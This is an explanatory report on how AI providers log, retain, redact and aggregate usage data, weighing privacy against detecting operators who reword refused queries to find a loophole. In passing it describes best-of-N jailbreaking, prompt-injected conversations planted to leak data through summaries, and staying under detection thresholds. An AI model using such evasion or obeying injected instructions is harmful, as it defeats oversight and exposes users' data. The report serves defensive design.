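# Privacy-preserving analysis of AI usage logs: protecting users and operators while detecting evasive querying

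## What AI usage logs contain and whom they can expose

A usage log is the stored record of requests to an AI model, the model's answers, and data about them such as the account, the time and any safety scores. Companies that run AI models use these logs to trace faults, catch abuse and learn what people do with the models. The logs also contain secrets, such as people's symptoms and debts, and business plans shared with nobody else. Privacy-preserving analysis is a family of methods for learning from a usage log without exposing those secrets: recording less, deleting sooner, publishing only totals, having a language model summarise large groups of conversations, adding mathematical noise, or running the analysis on hardware that hides the data even from its owner.

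These methods suit questions about large groups, such as how many people ask a model about tax. It is harder to find out whether a particular business is querying a model to learn how to get round a rule, because someone has to single out that business in a log that also holds the records of thousands of honest businesses.

### The four parties

The provider is the company that runs the model and holds the log. An operator is a business that builds a product on the provider's model or uses the model to run AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. A user is a person who talks to the model, directly or through an operator's product. The overseer checks the log for rule-breaking and may be the provider's safety staff, an auditor or a regulator.

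One party can fill two of these roles. Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should behave defines operators and users by their role in the conversation, so a lone developer who uses her own app is both. Some operators run automated pipelines with no human user. The log of such a pipeline may include no details of anyone's private life but still hold a lot of information that belongs to the operator.

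The parties also need different things from the record. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) point out in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a full trace of an agent's work may expose sensitive data or proprietary reasoning, while a short summary may leave out the evidence needed to challenge a decision. They recommend a separate view for each role, all tied to the same source record.

### One log entry, field by field

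Amazon's cloud business, AWS, documents a log format in *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. An operator can use this logging to keep a copy of its own traffic, but it is off by default. The table follows that format, with invented values for a drug company whose staff put questions to a model. The safety score in the last row is an addition to the AWS format.

| Field | Invented value | What it reveals about the user | What it reveals about the operator |
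|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March 2026, 23:40 | Working hours and, over many entries, a daily routine | When a project began and how fast it moves |
| Account | The drug company's account number | Who the employer is | That the company is a customer |
| Caller's identity | Role "formulation", with a staff user name | Which person asked | Which department is at work on the subject |
| Tags | "team: inhaler" | The person's assignment | The existence of an unannounced project |
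| Request text | "May we sell our licensed tablet drug as an inhaler under the present licence?" | Knowledge, worries, style of writing | The product plan |
| Tool call | A search of the company's trial database | What the person looked up | Which internal systems the company has |
| Answer | "No. The licence covers tablets only." | The advice the person received | The legal obstacle in the plan |
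| Token counts (length of text) | 25 in, 150 out | Little from one entry | How much work each team does with the model |
| Safety score | 4 out of 5 | That software found the person suspicious | A mark against the company |

The text fields are the obvious risk, but the other fields also reveal a fair amount on their own. AWS publishes a ready-made search that ranks callers by the total length of their requests without using the text. AWS also fills in every field except the tags automatically, so an operator can keep a project name out of its log by leaving the tags blank, but it cannot omit the caller's identity.

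Logging can expose more when an AI system uses tools. A sample log entry from Sumo Logic, a vendor of log-analysis software, includes an individual's user name at the end of the identity field and, in the request, the definition of one of the operator's tools, including the structure of the data it expects. A rival could learn from such definitions how a product works. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes how an outside service that an agent calls, such as a flight-booking site, can also keep its own log. A company that has no contract with the provider then holds information about the operator's business.

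The safety score needs the most caution of all the fields because it is a program's guess, and a reader who sees only the score cannot tell whether the request was harmful. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), which presents Anthropic's system for grouping and summarising conversations, reports that the company's safety classifiers often flagged people who wanted help with a résumé, harmless programming questions that touched on security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025), a survey of privacy risks around language models, reports that Anthropic's terms as of September 2025 allowed it to keep safety scores for up to seven years after a prompt was flagged.

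### Personal privacy and commercial confidentiality

Personal privacy concerns facts about a person, and chat logs contain many of them. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), locations appeared in 12.9% of turns, family or friends in 12.8% and health in 11.7%. Counting by conversation rather than by turn gives a higher figure. The audit in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) used a classifier and found explicit personal health information in about 21% of some 179,000 ChatGPT conversations.

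A model can often infer users' personal details even after the messages that openly state such details are deleted. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 consenting people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Of the 1.24 million messages, 34.5% contained personal information. They removed every message that a language model had flagged as openly stating age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then had a model infer each person's details from the rest. The model's F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. The first 5% of a history was enough for most of what the model inferred about country and gender.

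The country figure may slightly overstate the model's ability, because place names may have remained in the text used for the guessing test. Zaman and Garimella list removing them as a precaution, but their methods section describes using name-finding software only to count disclosures. The model also mistook half of the women for men and got the age of everyone 45 or over wrong, so some people are exposed and others are falsely profiled. Guessing someone's country does not reveal their name, but *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) warns that unusual wording can be enough to re-identify someone and argues for limits on collection and access rather than redaction alone.

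Commercial confidentiality covers facts that are worth money to a business because its rivals do not know them. Removing the user name from the entry in the table may leave no personal data in it, but anyone who reads the request still learns that the company is planning an inhaler. Data-protection law gives the company little help here because it applies to information that relates to a person.

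Business secrets are common in logs, including those from non-corporate accounts. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, information about a business or project appeared in 11.5% of turns, about as often as health information. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) mentions people who try to fix errors by pasting in source code that contains confidential information. Mireshghallah and Li recall that Samsung employees leaked proprietary data through ChatGPT in a similar way.

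Privacy tools often protect a company's identity without protecting its plans. Tamkin and colleagues define private information more broadly than most, including anything that could identify a specific organisation, such as a 15-person business. But a summary could omit every company name and still mention work on an inhaled version of a tablet drug. If only two companies sell that drug, the competitor knows whose plan it is.

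Chan and colleagues note that customers worried about their intellectual property can already get terms under which some cloud providers keep no log, or keep one only briefly, and check for abuse as requests arrive. These terms protect honest operators well, but they also leave an overseer without the series of past requests in which evasion shows.

### Advisory queries and evasive querying

In an advisory query, a user asks a model whether a rule allows a planned action. Asking is usually a sign of good faith. *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) builds on a theory by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast, in which a "classification institution", such as a chief, a council of elders or a court, helps a group keep order by declaring which conduct is punishable. Because everyone knows the verdicts, people can avoid punishment and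 agree on whom to punish. A rule-checking model could take over issuing the verdicts, but it would be useful only if businesses asked before they acted, and they will ask less if they expect to be investigated for asking.

Evasive querying means using queries to learn how to get around a rule or safeguard, for example by rewording a refused request many times. An evasive query can be identical to an advisory one. In a thought experiment from Anthropic, 1,000 different users send Claude the same question about which household chemicals combine into a dangerous gas. Most are curious or want to stay safe, and a few may mean harm, but no one can tell from a message which kind of user sent it. Anthropic also warns that people may split a harmful task into pieces that each look innocent.

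A series of queries holds more evidence than a single query. Even in an ordinary conversation, the last message is a poor guide to what the person wants. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* found that about half of the elements that defined a request in commercial logs appeared only in earlier turns. Comparing conversations across accounts can reveal even more. Tamkin and colleagues describe a large group of conversations, from many accounts, that all asked Claude for search-engine keywords on one topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together to abuse the service, and removed them.

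That case was fairly easy because honest users have little reason to run dozens of accounts in coordination. A single business that returns to one subject for months is harder to judge. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot determine the intention behind a request and may miss misuse spread over requests to several models.

### Operators A and B

Suppose a rule-checking model serves 20,000 operators. One rule it applies forbids companies from selling a licensed drug in a new form without a new licence.

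Operator A wants to sell an inhaled version of its drug without the required licence. It asks the model whether it may, and the model refuses to approve the sale. Over 90 days, operator A sends 60 reworded versions of the question, calling the inhaler a sample, then a refill, then an accessory, to find wording the model will approve.

Operator B, the drug company in the table, sends 60 similar questions over the same 90 days about its secret inhaler, which it wants to keep lawful. For example, it asks whether a lower dose, a different device or a trial in one hospital would need a new licence.

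The two logs look alike. Each shows one account, 60 requests at two every three days, the same rule, and runs of refusals and raised safety scores. Software that measures similarity between requests would rate the requests in both logs as similar, since they keep returning to one drug and one licence.

Operator A keeps the same plan and changes the wording, while operator B changes the plan itself. A person or program has to read the plans to see this difference, but the text that would clear operator B is also the text it most needs to keep private. The other 19,998 operators could be exposed too. If an overseer wrongly opened the records of one in every hundred honest operators, it would read the private business of about 200 companies.

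### Who might misuse the log or its reports

The curious employee already has access to the logs and reads them for personal reasons. Providers do let people read conversations. Mireshghallah and Li quote the terms for Gemini apps, in which Google tells users that human reviewers read and annotate their chats. Two ChatGPT users allege in a proposed class action that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. For operator B, the worst case is probably a reviewer who later takes a job with a competitor. An overseer with the same access can also abuse it, and Chan and colleagues warn that governments or companies could use records of agent activity for unjustified surveillance.

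Readers of published results have no access to the log, but they may be competitors looking for signs of a new product, or people in operator A's position who want to know what has worked for others. A detailed public report on evasive querying would teach the second group how to do it. Anthropic faced this problem when it shared summaries of Claude use with outside partners. It passed on most of the summaries that described misuse, but redacted those that described how users had got round its safeguards.

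An outside attacker with ordinary accounts can plant conversations, meaning he submits them so that a later summary reveals someone else's data. He might hide instructions in them for the model that writes the summaries, or submit enough of them to push a small group over the size at which the provider publishes a result. Mireshghallah and Li recount a related attack that worked, in which a malicious user got a coding agent with wide access to a company's database to read private data and write it into a support ticket.

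A thief can take the whole log, sometimes without having to break in. In January 2025 the security company Wiz discovered that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had left a database open to the public internet with more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys. Leaked keys make such a loss worse because they can give access to other systems. A month later, a breach at OmniGPT, a chatbot service, exposed over 34 million user messages. Mireshghallah and Li cite both cases.

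Litigants can obtain logs through a court. On 5 January 2026, a federal judge upheld an order requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs in the copyright suits brought by The New York Times and others. OpenAI had wanted to search by keyword and produce only the conversations that touched the plaintiffs' works. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) reports that the judge accepted that users' privacy interests were sincere, but thought that the reduced sample size, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting use of the material protected them well enough. He also noted that users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI. Zaman and Garimella's work suggests that removing identifying details protects people less than the court assumed. Removing those details also does not protect confidential content such as a product plan.

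Operator B has another reason to worry about courts. Legal privilege would ordinarily have covered its 60 questions if it had asked a lawyer, but Mireshghallah and Li point out that conversations with a language model have no established protection of that kind. A provider that deletes logs early to spare its customers this risk can face legal trouble itself. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the news publishers in the same copyright litigation later asked the court to sanction OpenAI, which they accuse of deleting ChatGPT conversation logs.

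## What to record, what to remove and when to delete it

Information that is never recorded in a usage log cannot leak from it. Under Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, an organisation may process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose (data minimisation). Under Article 5(1)(e), it may keep that data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires (storage limitation). A provider can apply the same limits to business secrets, which the GDPR does not cover, and commit to them by contract.

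Both rules turn on purpose, and different purposes need very different parts of the drug company's log entry.

| Purpose | Fields it needs | Fields it can do without | How long it needs them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Account, date, token counts | Text, tool calls, caller's identity, safety score | Until the customer settles the bill and any tax duty ends |
| Tracing a fault | Time, tool call, text of the failed request | Tags, safety score | Days or weeks |
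| Checking one request for abuse | Request text, answer | Account history, tags | Seconds |
| Counting what people use the model for | Subject of the request, month | Account, caller's identity, exact time | Until the count is done |
| Detecting evasion over many requests | Account, time, text, safety score | Tags, token counts | Months |

Some details are easy to remove. The entry's time field shows that someone at the drug company was at work at 23:40, but a bill needs only the date. The caller's identity is harder to remove. An overseer judging the company as a whole does not need to know which employee typed a question, but needs that field if a thief is using the employee's login. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, some recent misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers.

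Detecting evasion requires nearly all the sensitive fields, and requires keeping them longer than most other purposes do. A provider that lists it as a purpose can justify keeping almost everything, so the minimisation rule does little to limit what is kept until someone decides how much value to place on detection.

### How long providers keep ordinary and flagged records

Operators usually reach a model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API traffic for up to 30 days by default, which may include requests, answers and the output of safety classifiers. In June 2026, Anthropic likewise promised deletion within 30 days in *How long do you store my organization’s data?* By November, Anthropic's *API and data retention* described a stricter default, under which it keeps no API conversation content except for its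 most capable models and for features that cannot work without storage. An operator that cares about the difference should get the retention period written into its contract.

Consumers mostly control how long their chats are kept, by choosing whether to delete them. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, a chat that a user deletes disappears from her history immediately and from the company's storage within 30 days. If she allows training on her chats, Anthropic may keep them in de-identified form for up to five years. If she later withdraws permission, Anthropic excludes her chats from future training but does not remove them from training runs already in progress or from finished models. Anthropic also keeps the data attached to thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback for five years.

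In 2025, Google kept consumer Gemini chats for 18 months by default, and Microsoft did the same for consumer Copilot chats. Google kept human-reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deleted them. For businesses, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service kept prompts for up to 30 days to check for abuse, and Google's Gemini API kept them for 55 days.

Most of these limits no longer apply once a safety system flags a request. Anthropic may keep flagged requests and answers for up to two years, on both business and consumer accounts, and safety scores for up to seven. It could therefore keep an unfavorable score for operator B for up to five years after deleting the text operator B would need to explain it. It would be fairer to delete the score along with the text, or to store with the score a reviewer's finding on whether the flag was correct.

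### Zero data retention and its exceptions

Zero data retention is a contract term under which the provider, with stated exceptions, does not keep an operator's requests and answers after sending the answers. The requests still pass through the provider's computers, where the model processes them and safety software can score them.

The exceptions to zero data retention matter most to an operator whose questions look suspicious. Under these agreements, Anthropic may still keep flagged requests and answers for up to two years, and it also retains the results of its safety classifiers. OpenAI's main stated exception is narrower. It scans incoming images for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected images for manual review because the law requires it to report them, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

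A customer can also use a feature that the agreement does not cover without noticing. Some features, such as file storage and batch processing (sending many requests as one job and collecting the answers later), require the provider to store data.

| Record | Anthropic, standard terms | Anthropic, zero data retention | OpenAI, standard terms | OpenAI, zero data retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API request and answer | 30 days or less | Nothing after the answer goes out | Up to 30 days | Nothing after the answer goes out |
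| Flagged request and answer | Up to 2 years | Up to 2 years | Longer than 30 days if OpenAI needs it to prevent harm | Suspected child-abuse images only |
| Batch job | 29 days | 29 days | Until the customer deletes it | Until the customer deletes it |
| Uploaded file | Until deletion or expiry | Until deletion or expiry | Until deletion or expiry | Until deletion or expiry |

If a developer at operator B sends the 60 questions as a batch job, Anthropic holds them for 29 days despite its zero-data-retention agreement with B, and the API gives no warning. Anthropic blocks such requests for organisations that have switched on its settings for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, and the API returns an error listing the features they may not use. Anthropic could presumably offer the same block to customers with zero data retention, which would prevent an easy mistake.

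If OpenAI reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risk, it can withdraw zero data retention for particular models from a particular customer, after written notice. It may then keep whatever its classifiers flag in that customer's traffic and have people read it. This is well targeted, because it exposes one operator's records without affecting the other 19,999 operators. But it applies only from the date of the notice, so earlier requests are gone, and a company in operator A's position would know to stop.

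### Special terms for the most capable models

In June 2026 Anthropic decided that its strongest models, which it calls Covered Models, were too risky to offer without logging their use. By November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to their 5.2 versions. The company requires all requests to these models, and the models' answers, to be kept for 30 days, even when customers use them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. A business with zero data retention can turn on storage for one workspace and keep zero retention in the others.

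The reason is that some misuse is visible only across many requests, which is also why operator A is hard to catch. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for example after a flag, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access.

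Customers still objected to the retention requirement. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, health-care providers and law firms could not adopt the models on these terms and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use. *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* (Metz) quotes a company report in which Anthropic predicted that the policy would be unpopular and might hurt its business if competitors did not follow. OpenAI instead said in August that it would continue to offer zero data retention for frontier models, and previewed a monitoring system, Private Safety Processing, to make that possible. Two weeks later Anthropic announced its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and gave eligible customers temporary zero data retention until the system was ready. A public beta opened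 on 23 November.

In both systems, the customer stores the requests and answers in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys, and the provider's software scans them there for patterns. Anthropic's version keeps the 30-day requirement. According to Metz, the software makes occasional 15-minute scans. If it finds something, it produces a report called a Safety Case. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that this report contains neither prompts nor responses. The customer's security team handles the follow-up. Anthropic also receives an alert but cannot open the records behind it. In OpenAI's version, the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI sees only its category and severity.

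The stored records may include the model's reasoning as well as the requests and answers. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) adds that the customer's own staff cannot read them directly because the system writes them in a protected format. "Zero retention" here therefore means that the provider holds nothing, but the log still exists, and a thief or a court might reach it through the customer.

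This division of labour is sensible for a bank worried about a rogue employee, a stolen login or an AI agent that exceeds its instructions, because the bank wants to know and has staff cleared to read the material. It works badly when the customer is the suspect, since operator A's own security team would receive the report about operator A's rewordings. The provider could suspend the account based on the alert alone, but without the text, an alert about operator B would look the same. OpenAI's answer is to let customers appeal and choose to share the relevant records, which would help operator B but require it to show its plan to someone.

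Both systems also target a different kind of wrongdoing from evasive querying. Anthropic lists attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and signs of stolen credentials. The systems would probably not flag a company shopping for a lenient reading of a drug-licensing rule.

### Courts and laws that lengthen retention

Every retention promise above has an exception for legal duties, and in 2025 that exception applied to most ChatGPT users. In May 2025 a magistrate judge in the New York Times copyright litigation ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The order covered consumer accounts and API customers on ordinary terms, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero data retention. OpenAI's duty to preserve new material ended on 26 September 2025, except for certain accounts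 that the news publishers had identified. The material it had already saved remained available for the case.

Regulation can also set a minimum retention period. Article 19 of the EU's AI Act requires a company that supplies a high-risk AI system to keep any of the system's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for businesses that use such a system. These duties have not started. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, which took effect on 27 July, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

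A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because people ask it about rules, so the six-month minimum would not automatically apply to the model that operators A and B consult. Where the minimum does apply, the Act requires a record of events that helps to trace risks, and a provider may be able to meet that requirement without keeping the full text of every request.

Businesses sometimes extend retention for their own compliance departments. Anthropic offers corporate customers an interface for auditing their staff's use. It keeps a feed of account activity for six years and, by default, transcripts of sessions on employees' own machines for the same period. An operator that negotiates over the provider's 30-day retention period may therefore have a much longer record of the same work in its own audit system.

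### What a short log misses

Suppose the overseer's software flags an account for review when it finds 25 related queries from that account in the log. Operator A sends one query every 1.5 days, so a 30-day log holds only 20 queries at a time and the review never happens. A 90-day log holds all 60. The 25th query arrives 36 days after the first, so keeping queries for any longer than that is enough to trigger the review.

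This assumes that no single query is bad enough for a classifier to flag. If every query were flagged, Anthropic's two-year rule for flagged content would preserve the whole series. But operator A's questions read like ordinary regulatory queries, and a raised score may not be high enough to trigger a flag. The 30-day window is long enough to record faster attacks, such as hundreds of variations sent in one afternoon.

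A patient evader can also adapt to a longer log. If operator A knows the trigger, it can stop at 24 queries in each window, which allows about 292 queries a year with a 30-day log and about 97 with a 90-day log. Keeping logs for 90 days instead of 30 therefore slows the search for a loophole to a third of the speed, which may make the search not worth the trouble but does not prevent it.

Keeping logs for longer also exposes other operators' requests. If all 20,000 operators sent queries as often as operator A, a 30-day log would hold 400,000 requests and a 90-day log 1.2 million, nearly all from honest businesses. A thief, a curious employee or a litigant could gain access to the extra 800,000. Operator B, which sends queries at the same rate as operator A, would reach the trigger of 25 on the same day. Lowering the trigger to 15 would work with a 30-day log, but it would bring both companies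 to review sooner, along with others that send queries less often.

A compromise is to delete the text after 30 days but keep a running count of related queries for each account. When the count reaches 25 on day 36, the reviewer can still open the latest 20 requests, which should be enough to see whether the user is changing the plan or only the wording. The provider needs a way to link new queries to deleted ones, such as a stored fingerprint of the old text. The count is itself a lasting mark against the account, so it should expire too. For slow evasion, this still seems better than tripling the size of the log.

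### Removing names from the text

Redaction removes or masks the identifying parts of a text and keeps the rest. The oldest software searches for fixed patterns, which works well for email addresses and card numbers because they follow a regular format. Names do not, so newer tools use a trained model that labels each word from its context and can distinguish the name Rose from the flower. A general language model can also rewrite the passage, for example by changing "my daughter's school in Leeds" to "a relative's school".

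OpenAI has released Privacy Filter, a redaction tool that anyone can download. According to *OpenAI Privacy Filter Redacts Personal Data Before AI Processing*, companies are meant to run it over documents, chats and logs before the text reaches an AI system. EgoistAI's blog post *OpenAI's Privacy Filter* lists eight categories of text that the tool detects: names, addresses, emails, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets. The post also notes that a small version can run in a web browser, so names need never leave the user's computer.

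The post reports a recall of 98.08% for the tool on a corrected version of a public benchmark, so it finds about 98 of every 100 items it should mask. Its precision is 96.79%, so about three of every 100 items it masks are harmless. These figures are good for a single message, though the blog is a weak source for them. Over a long history, the misses add up. If an employee mentions a colleague's name once in each of 60 requests, and the tool misses each mention independently 1.92% of the time, there is about a 69% chance that it misses at least one.

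Real conversations are also harder to filter than benchmarks. International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily* describes an investigation by the news site 404 Media, which found that hundreds of OpenAI contractors read excerpts from ChatGPT conversations and rate possible answers. OpenAI runs the excerpts through Privacy Filter first, but acknowledged to 404 Media that the filter can miss unusual identifying details and content that is personally significant in context, particularly in short conversations. The contractors do not see user names, but each excerpt comes with a summary of the user's past interactions, sometimes including a location, which makes removing names from the chat less effective.

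Operator B's question about the inhaler contains nothing in the eight categories, so even a perfect filter would pass it unchanged. A language model could protect the plan by rewriting the question as "asks whether a licence covers a new form of a product". But the same rewriting would turn operator A's questions about a sample, a refill and an accessory into one sentence repeated 60 times, and operator B's questions about different doses, devices and trials into something very similar. Careful redaction would therefore remove the details that distinguish evasion from planning.

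Researchers have measured how much redacted text still reveals about people. Zaman and Garimella tested for traits such as gender, not names. Tianshi Li's *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) tested whether redacted interviews could be traced to individuals. The interviews came from a set Anthropic had published, in which 125 scientists discussed their use of AI, with identifying details removed. Using what the scientists said about their research, commercially available language models with web search linked six of 24 interviews to specific scientific works, and so to their authors. Scientists are easier to identify this way than most people because they publish their work. But companies also publish, in patents, trial registers and job advertisements, so a redacted question about an inhaler could be traced to operator B in the same way.

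### Replacing account numbers with pseudonyms

An overseer can count an account's queries without knowing whose account it is, so the provider can replace each account number with a pseudonym, a code that stays the same for that account.

The obvious method is a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length string that nobody can directly reverse. On its own this is weak. There are only 20,000 operators, so anyone with a list of account numbers can hash them all in a moment and look for matches. A keyed hash fixes this by mixing in a secret number, the key:

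pseudonym = H(key, account number)

Without the key, nobody can use the list of account numbers to work out which account a pseudonym belongs to. The provider can give the key to a separate team and let analysts see only the pseudonyms. If a pattern looks serious enough, that team computes the pseudonym of every account and finds the one that matches.

A permanent pseudonym becomes riskier as records accumulate under it. After a year, the code for operator B is attached to every question its staff have asked, and a single question that reveals the operator identifies the source of all the others. The usual remedy is to change the key periodically. Each account then gets a new pseudonym, and nobody without both keys can link it to the old one from the codes alone.

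Changing the key every 30 days splits operator A into three apparent accounts with 20 queries each, so none reaches 25. A 90-day log may still hold the full text of all 60 queries, but a program that counts by pseudonym finds no more than it would in a 30-day log.

The provider can keep the old keys and rejoin the histories when it has cause, but the protection against long-term tracking depends on who holds the keys and what rules bind them. Destroying the old keys secures that protection but permanently prevents counting across key changes. An overseer that wants to catch operator A has to use the same key for well over 36 days.

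Destroying the keys also protects operator B less than it appears to. Operator B has a different code in each of three successive months, but the queries under all three codes concern the same drug, licence and device. Anyone who reads the text can link the codes again, and so can an overseer's software if it compares texts instead of codes. Changing keys protects operators most when the text has been deleted or heavily reduced and the log holds little beyond times, counts and scores.

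### When a log counts as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so providers have a good reason to claim that a cleaned log is anonymous. Anthropic's terms, for instance, allow it to keep anonymised data for research for longer than the ordinary periods. European regulators have long judged such claims by three tests, which their joint advisory body, the Article 29 Working Party, set out in 2014, before the European Data Protection Board replaced it:

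- **Singling out:** can someone isolate the records of one person in the data?
- **Linkability:** can someone connect two records about the same person, within the data or across two sets of data?
- **Inference:** can someone deduce a fact about a person, with high probability, from other facts in the data?

Pseudonymised data remains personal data for anyone who can reverse the pseudonyms. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held, in *EDPS v SRB*, that it is not always personal data for a recipient who has no realistic means of identifying the people in it. Results like Li's change which means are realistic, because a search that once took an investigator days can now be done by anyone with a subscription to a language model.

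A redacted log with stable pseudonyms does poorly on all three tests. The pseudonyms are designed to single out each account's records and link them together, and a model can infer a good deal from the remaining text. Changing keys often and redacting more heavily improve the result, but each removes information the overseer was using. To find operator A, the overseer has to single out one account and link its requests over weeks, so a log that passed all three tests would not help. The tests protect people rather than companies, but they still matter here because most accounts have people behind them.

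## Reporting only totals and large groups

If a provider cannot make individual records anonymous, it can keep the log closed and release only counts and totals. Anthropic (2025) did this for business traffic in an Economic Index report that covers its API customers. The report gave the share of traffic for each kind of task, including around 5% for developing and evaluating AI systems and a little under half for computer and mathematical work. Nobody can read a customer's request in these figures, but a total can still expose a business if that business sent most of the requests behind it or if someone can subtract one total from another.

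National statistical offices publish figures on turnover and employment that companies' competitors read, so the offices have worked on this problem for decades. *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025) collects the European offices' methods, most of which also work for usage logs.

### Minimum group sizes and k-anonymity

A provider that sets a minimum group size withholds any result based on fewer contributors than that minimum. The handbook's chapter on business figures, *Magnitude tabular data*, gives three as the usual minimum. A total from one company is that company's own figure. If two companies contribute, each can subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's. With three, no company can work out another's exact figure alone. Higher minimums guard against companies that pool their figures, or an adviser who works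 for several of them. In Britain the minimum is often five, according to the Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026), because a 1947 law forbids official statisticians to disclose how many businesses are behind a figure if there are fewer than five.

K-anonymity applies the same idea to a table of individual records by requiring every record to share its identifying details with at least k − 1 others. Suppose the provider releases one row per operator, listing its industry, country and number of staff, along with the subject it asks about most. With k = 5, operator B can appear as "drug maker, Ireland, 50 to 249 staff" only if at least four other operators fit that description. If fewer do, the provider drops the row or makes the details vaguer, for instance by replacing Ireland with Europe.

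K-anonymity hides which row belongs to operator B, but not what the rows have in common. If all five drug makers in the group ask mostly about inhalers, a competitor learns B's plan without knowing which row is B's. Free text is even harder to protect, since almost any detail in it might identify someone. For this reason, Tamkin and colleagues found it difficult to offer k-anonymity for their system's written summaries.

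### Which contributors to count

Suppose 1,000 conversations in one month concern inhaled versions of tablet drugs. A provider that reports only groups of at least 100 conversations would publish this figure, even if all 1,000 came from operator B. Adding a minimum number of users would not protect B, because B may have 200 employees who use the model. A minimum number of accounts would not protect B either, because a large company may have a separate account for each department.

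The provider therefore has to count operators as well and treat related companies as one. The Government Analysis Function applies its minimum to enterprise groups, meaning all the companies under common ownership. *Magnitude tabular data* recommends adding a company's branches together before running any test. Tamkin and colleagues set minimums only for conversations and accounts, which made sense because they left out business customers.

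Providers can count organisations fairly easily when a customer has a central contract. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) uses ChatGPT Enterprise records that list each organisation's identifier, weekly messages, active users and output length. These records do not cover personal accounts. If operator B's staff use personal accounts for work, the provider may not realise that the conversations come from one company.

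A minimum also works only if the contributors are independent. British statisticians sample from a register of real businesses, but anyone can open several accounts with an AI provider. If operator B were the only one asking about inhalers, a competitor could ask about them from four accounts to bring the group up to a minimum of five. It could then subtract its own queries from the published total to find B's. Counting only verified businesses would make this more expensive.

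### When one operator dominates a total

A total from 50 operators can still reveal one operator's figure if the other 49 send very little. This happens often in business data because companies differ so much in size. In *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW*, Webb, Protivash and colleagues (2025) contrast an ice-cream shop that has a handful of employees with Disneyland Resort in California, which has about 36,000.

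Hundepool and colleagues distinguish frequency tables, which count contributors, from magnitude tables, which add up an amount such as each contributor's turnover. Although a table of queries looks like a frequency table, a provider that wants to protect operators should treat each operator's query count as an amount and apply the tests for magnitude tables, because a single operator can add hundreds of queries.

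One of these tests is the p% rule. The provider withholds a total if

T − x₁ − x₂ < (p / 100) × x₁

where T is the total, x₁ is the largest contribution and x₂ is the second largest. Suppose operators send 1,000 queries about new forms of licensed drugs. One operator sends 700, another sends 250, and the rest send 50 between them. With p = 10, the provider compares 1,000 − 700 − 250 = 50 with 10% of 700, which is 70. Since 50 is less than 70, it withholds the total.

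The rule works this way because the second-largest operator can make the closest estimate of the largest operator's count. It would subtract its own 250 queries from the total of 1,000 and conclude that the largest operator sent at most 750. That is about 7% above the true figure. The provider could not publish the total with p = 10, which requires a margin of at least 10%, but could with p = 5. Statistical offices typically set p between 5 and 25, depending on how sensitive the figures are.

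The alternative is the (n,k) rule, or dominance rule, which withholds a total if the n largest contributors account for more than k% of it. The Government Analysis Function's examples include (1,75) and (2,90). The table compares these two versions with the p% rule on three totals. The last two totals are scaled-down examples from *Magnitude tabular data*.

| Total | Largest operator | Second largest | All others | p% rule, p = 10 | (1,75) rule | (2,90) rule |
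|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 700 | 250 | 50 | Withhold | Publish | Withhold |
| 1,000 | 500 | 490 | 10 | Withhold | Publish | Withhold |
| 1,100 | 520 | 500 | 80 | Publish | Publish | Withhold |

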